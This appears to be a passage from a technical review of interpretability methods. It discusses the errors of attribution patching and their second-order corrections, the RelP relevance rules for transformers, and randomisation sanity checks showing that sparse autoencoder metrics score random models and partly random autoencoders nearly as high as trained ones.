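*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares estimated and measured effects on 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error was 7 to 69 per cent of the range of measured effects, depending on the combination. It was above 40 per cent on all five tests of factual recall.

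Most of the error came from the response of the rest of the network, not from curvature at the component itself. A correction based on the component's own activation function made the estimates far worse. Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion for the whole network:

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The earlier function x(3 − x) shows what this term does. If we replace x = 2 with x = 0, the gradient predicts a change of (−2) × (−1) = +2, but the output actually falls by 2. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) × (−2)² = −4, and the corrected estimate is −2, which is exact.

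Real networks are not quadratic, and how well the correction worked varied by model and task. For Llama-3.1-8B on the task with swapped names, the correction reduced the error from 20 to 8 per cent, and splitting the change into five steps reduced it to 4 per cent. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single step increased the error from 22 to 47 per cent. On factual recall, most of the error remained even with five steps; in one case it fell only from 69 to 64 per cent. With the same amount of computation, the stepwise correction was about as accurate as integrated gradients applied to each head separately.

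These errors can change which heads a researcher picks out. In GPT-2, one head known to detect repeated names had the seventh-largest measured effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

The second-order term explains the errors well, but the practical case for using it as a correction is weaker. Correcting the estimate for one suspect component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while replacing the component's activation and measuring the effect takes a single forward pass and gives an exact result.

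In a follow-up, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use such measurements to correct the estimates. They noticed that the errors for many components on one prompt have the same sign, so they measure a small representative sample and add the median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining time to measure the components with the largest estimates. This reduced the average error by 17 to 26 per cent on Gemma-2-9B and by 14 to 18 per cent on Qwen3-32B, compared with using all the time to measure the components with the largest estimates.

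We need only the likely size of each error to decide which components to measure, but we also need its sign to correct an estimate, because a correction in the wrong direction makes the estimate worse. Zhang and colleagues had this problem when they used errors from earlier prompts to correct each component's average effect. The correction removed 75 to 79 per cent of the error on factual recall, but on the swapped-names task it increased the error for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by 52 per cent. They had taken the earlier measurements where the estimates were large, and those cases may not have been typical.

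### Relevance rules for transformers

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Its backward pass follows the chain rule through linear layers and treats some other quantities as constants. A normalisation layer divides activations by their spread, and RelP holds the divisor constant. The activation function GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and RelP holds Φ(x) constant.

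The GELU rule replaces the slope at x with the average slope between 0 and x, which is Φ(x). At x = −1 the true slope is −0.08 and the average slope is 0.16, so the two have opposite signs. For a large change in activation, the average slope may be the better guide, much as IG can be better than a single gradient.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts with swapped names. The table shows some of the Pearson correlations. MLP layers are the blocks of neurons between attention layers, and the residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

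| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP layers | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP layers | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the exception was close. The gains were smallest for attention, where the plain gradient often worked well already. Neither method matched the measurements closely on Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested. A high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, since multiplying them all by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. All of these results come from one simple task.

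These LRP rules let negative contributions through, so the theorem about non-negative matrices, which explains the collapse of the z+ rule, doesn't apply to them. A variant of LRP that favours positive contributions could bring the problem back. RelP depends on how a network is written, which was an objection to LRP for scoring pixels. That objection is weaker here because attention heads and neurons are themselves parts of a particular implementation.

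Agreement with activation patching is also an imperfect standard. Replacing one component at a time can miss the effect of two heads when either can compensate for the loss of the other, just as changing one feature at a time missed the output's dependence on both features.

### Random language models with interpretable features

The randomisation test has also reached sparse autoencoders, but these experiments test learned features, not gradients. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

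x ≈ Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

The encoder computes the strengths zⱼ, most of which are zero, and the decoder stores the directions dⱼ. Researchers hope that each feature j corresponds to a concept the model uses. To score a feature, they have a language model describe the texts that activate it, then test how well a language model can predict from the description where else the feature is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. For some random versions, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random weights of the same mean and variance, with or without replacing the embeddings. For another, they used the model's weights from before training. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the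 features of trained and random models had similar automated interpretability scores.

In a control, Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random embedding, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the high scores depend on each token having a consistent embedding. Even in a random network, a token that always enters with the same embedding produces similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature that responds to it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

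The image results had a similar cause, since there too the structure of the input survived random weights and looked meaningful. But Adebayo and colleagues compared two maps of the same image, so a close match meant that the map hardly depended on the weights. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder for each model and compared average scores, which could be equal even if the two sets of features had nothing in common. Their result therefore weakens the score as evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the features are independent of the weights. Dropping signs played no part in this result. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may still capture more from trained models than from random ones.

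Those who replied to the paper mostly accepted its result but disputed its importance. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter argued that features for single tokens are the easiest to describe, so a high average score is unsurprising. Another blamed the evaluation and expected the features of random models to be much worse on inspection. In a 2023 check quoted in the discussion, Anthropic researchers found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but could not make sense of most of the others. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, make the related criticism that scores based on written descriptions mix the quality of the descriptions with that of the features.

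Other measures separate trained models from random ones better. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms that features from a random GPT-2 can get high scores, but finds that they don't recur when the autoencoder is trained again from a different random start. But recurrence is a demanding standard even for trained models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30 per cent of the features in one large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B were shared between random starts. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's activations without an autoencoder. Its unsupervised search of three random models found only one candidate in 600 attempts, and that candidate was incoherent.

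### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random. They either froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or required the decoder's directions to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. They report that these baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), which tests whether a few features can identify a concept such as a text's language. The baselines scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others.

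The version whose decoder could move a limited amount came closest overall to the trained autoencoder, but it could still learn a good deal. Its encoder was free to train, and a decoder direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in the 2,304-dimensional activations of the main experiments. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some measures. In one comparison they explained about 60 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 79 per cent for the version with limited movement and 85 per cent for the trained autoencoder. On probing, though, even a completely random decoder matched the trained one at one setting, with both scoring 0.70.

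Noise in the metrics complicates these comparisons. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated standard evaluations of one autoencoder with different random seeds. Two single scores differed reliably only if the gap was at least 0.035 for probing with one feature, or 0.016 for interpretability. The probing gap of 0.03 could therefore be noise, while the interpretability gap, also 0.03, probably isn't. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because Korznikov and colleagues used other autoencoders and a somewhat different interpretability test.

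Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than a judgement of autoencoders. Their experiment with artificial data supports this criticism more directly, because they knew the true features. In the more realistic setting, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features.

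Gradient scores still need such baselines. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) used attribution patching to count the autoencoder features whose estimated effect exceeded a fixed threshold. The trained autoencoder had 328. Replacing its encoder with a random one raised the count to 3,040, because the random encoder activated nearly every feature and each still had a meaningful direction in the decoder.
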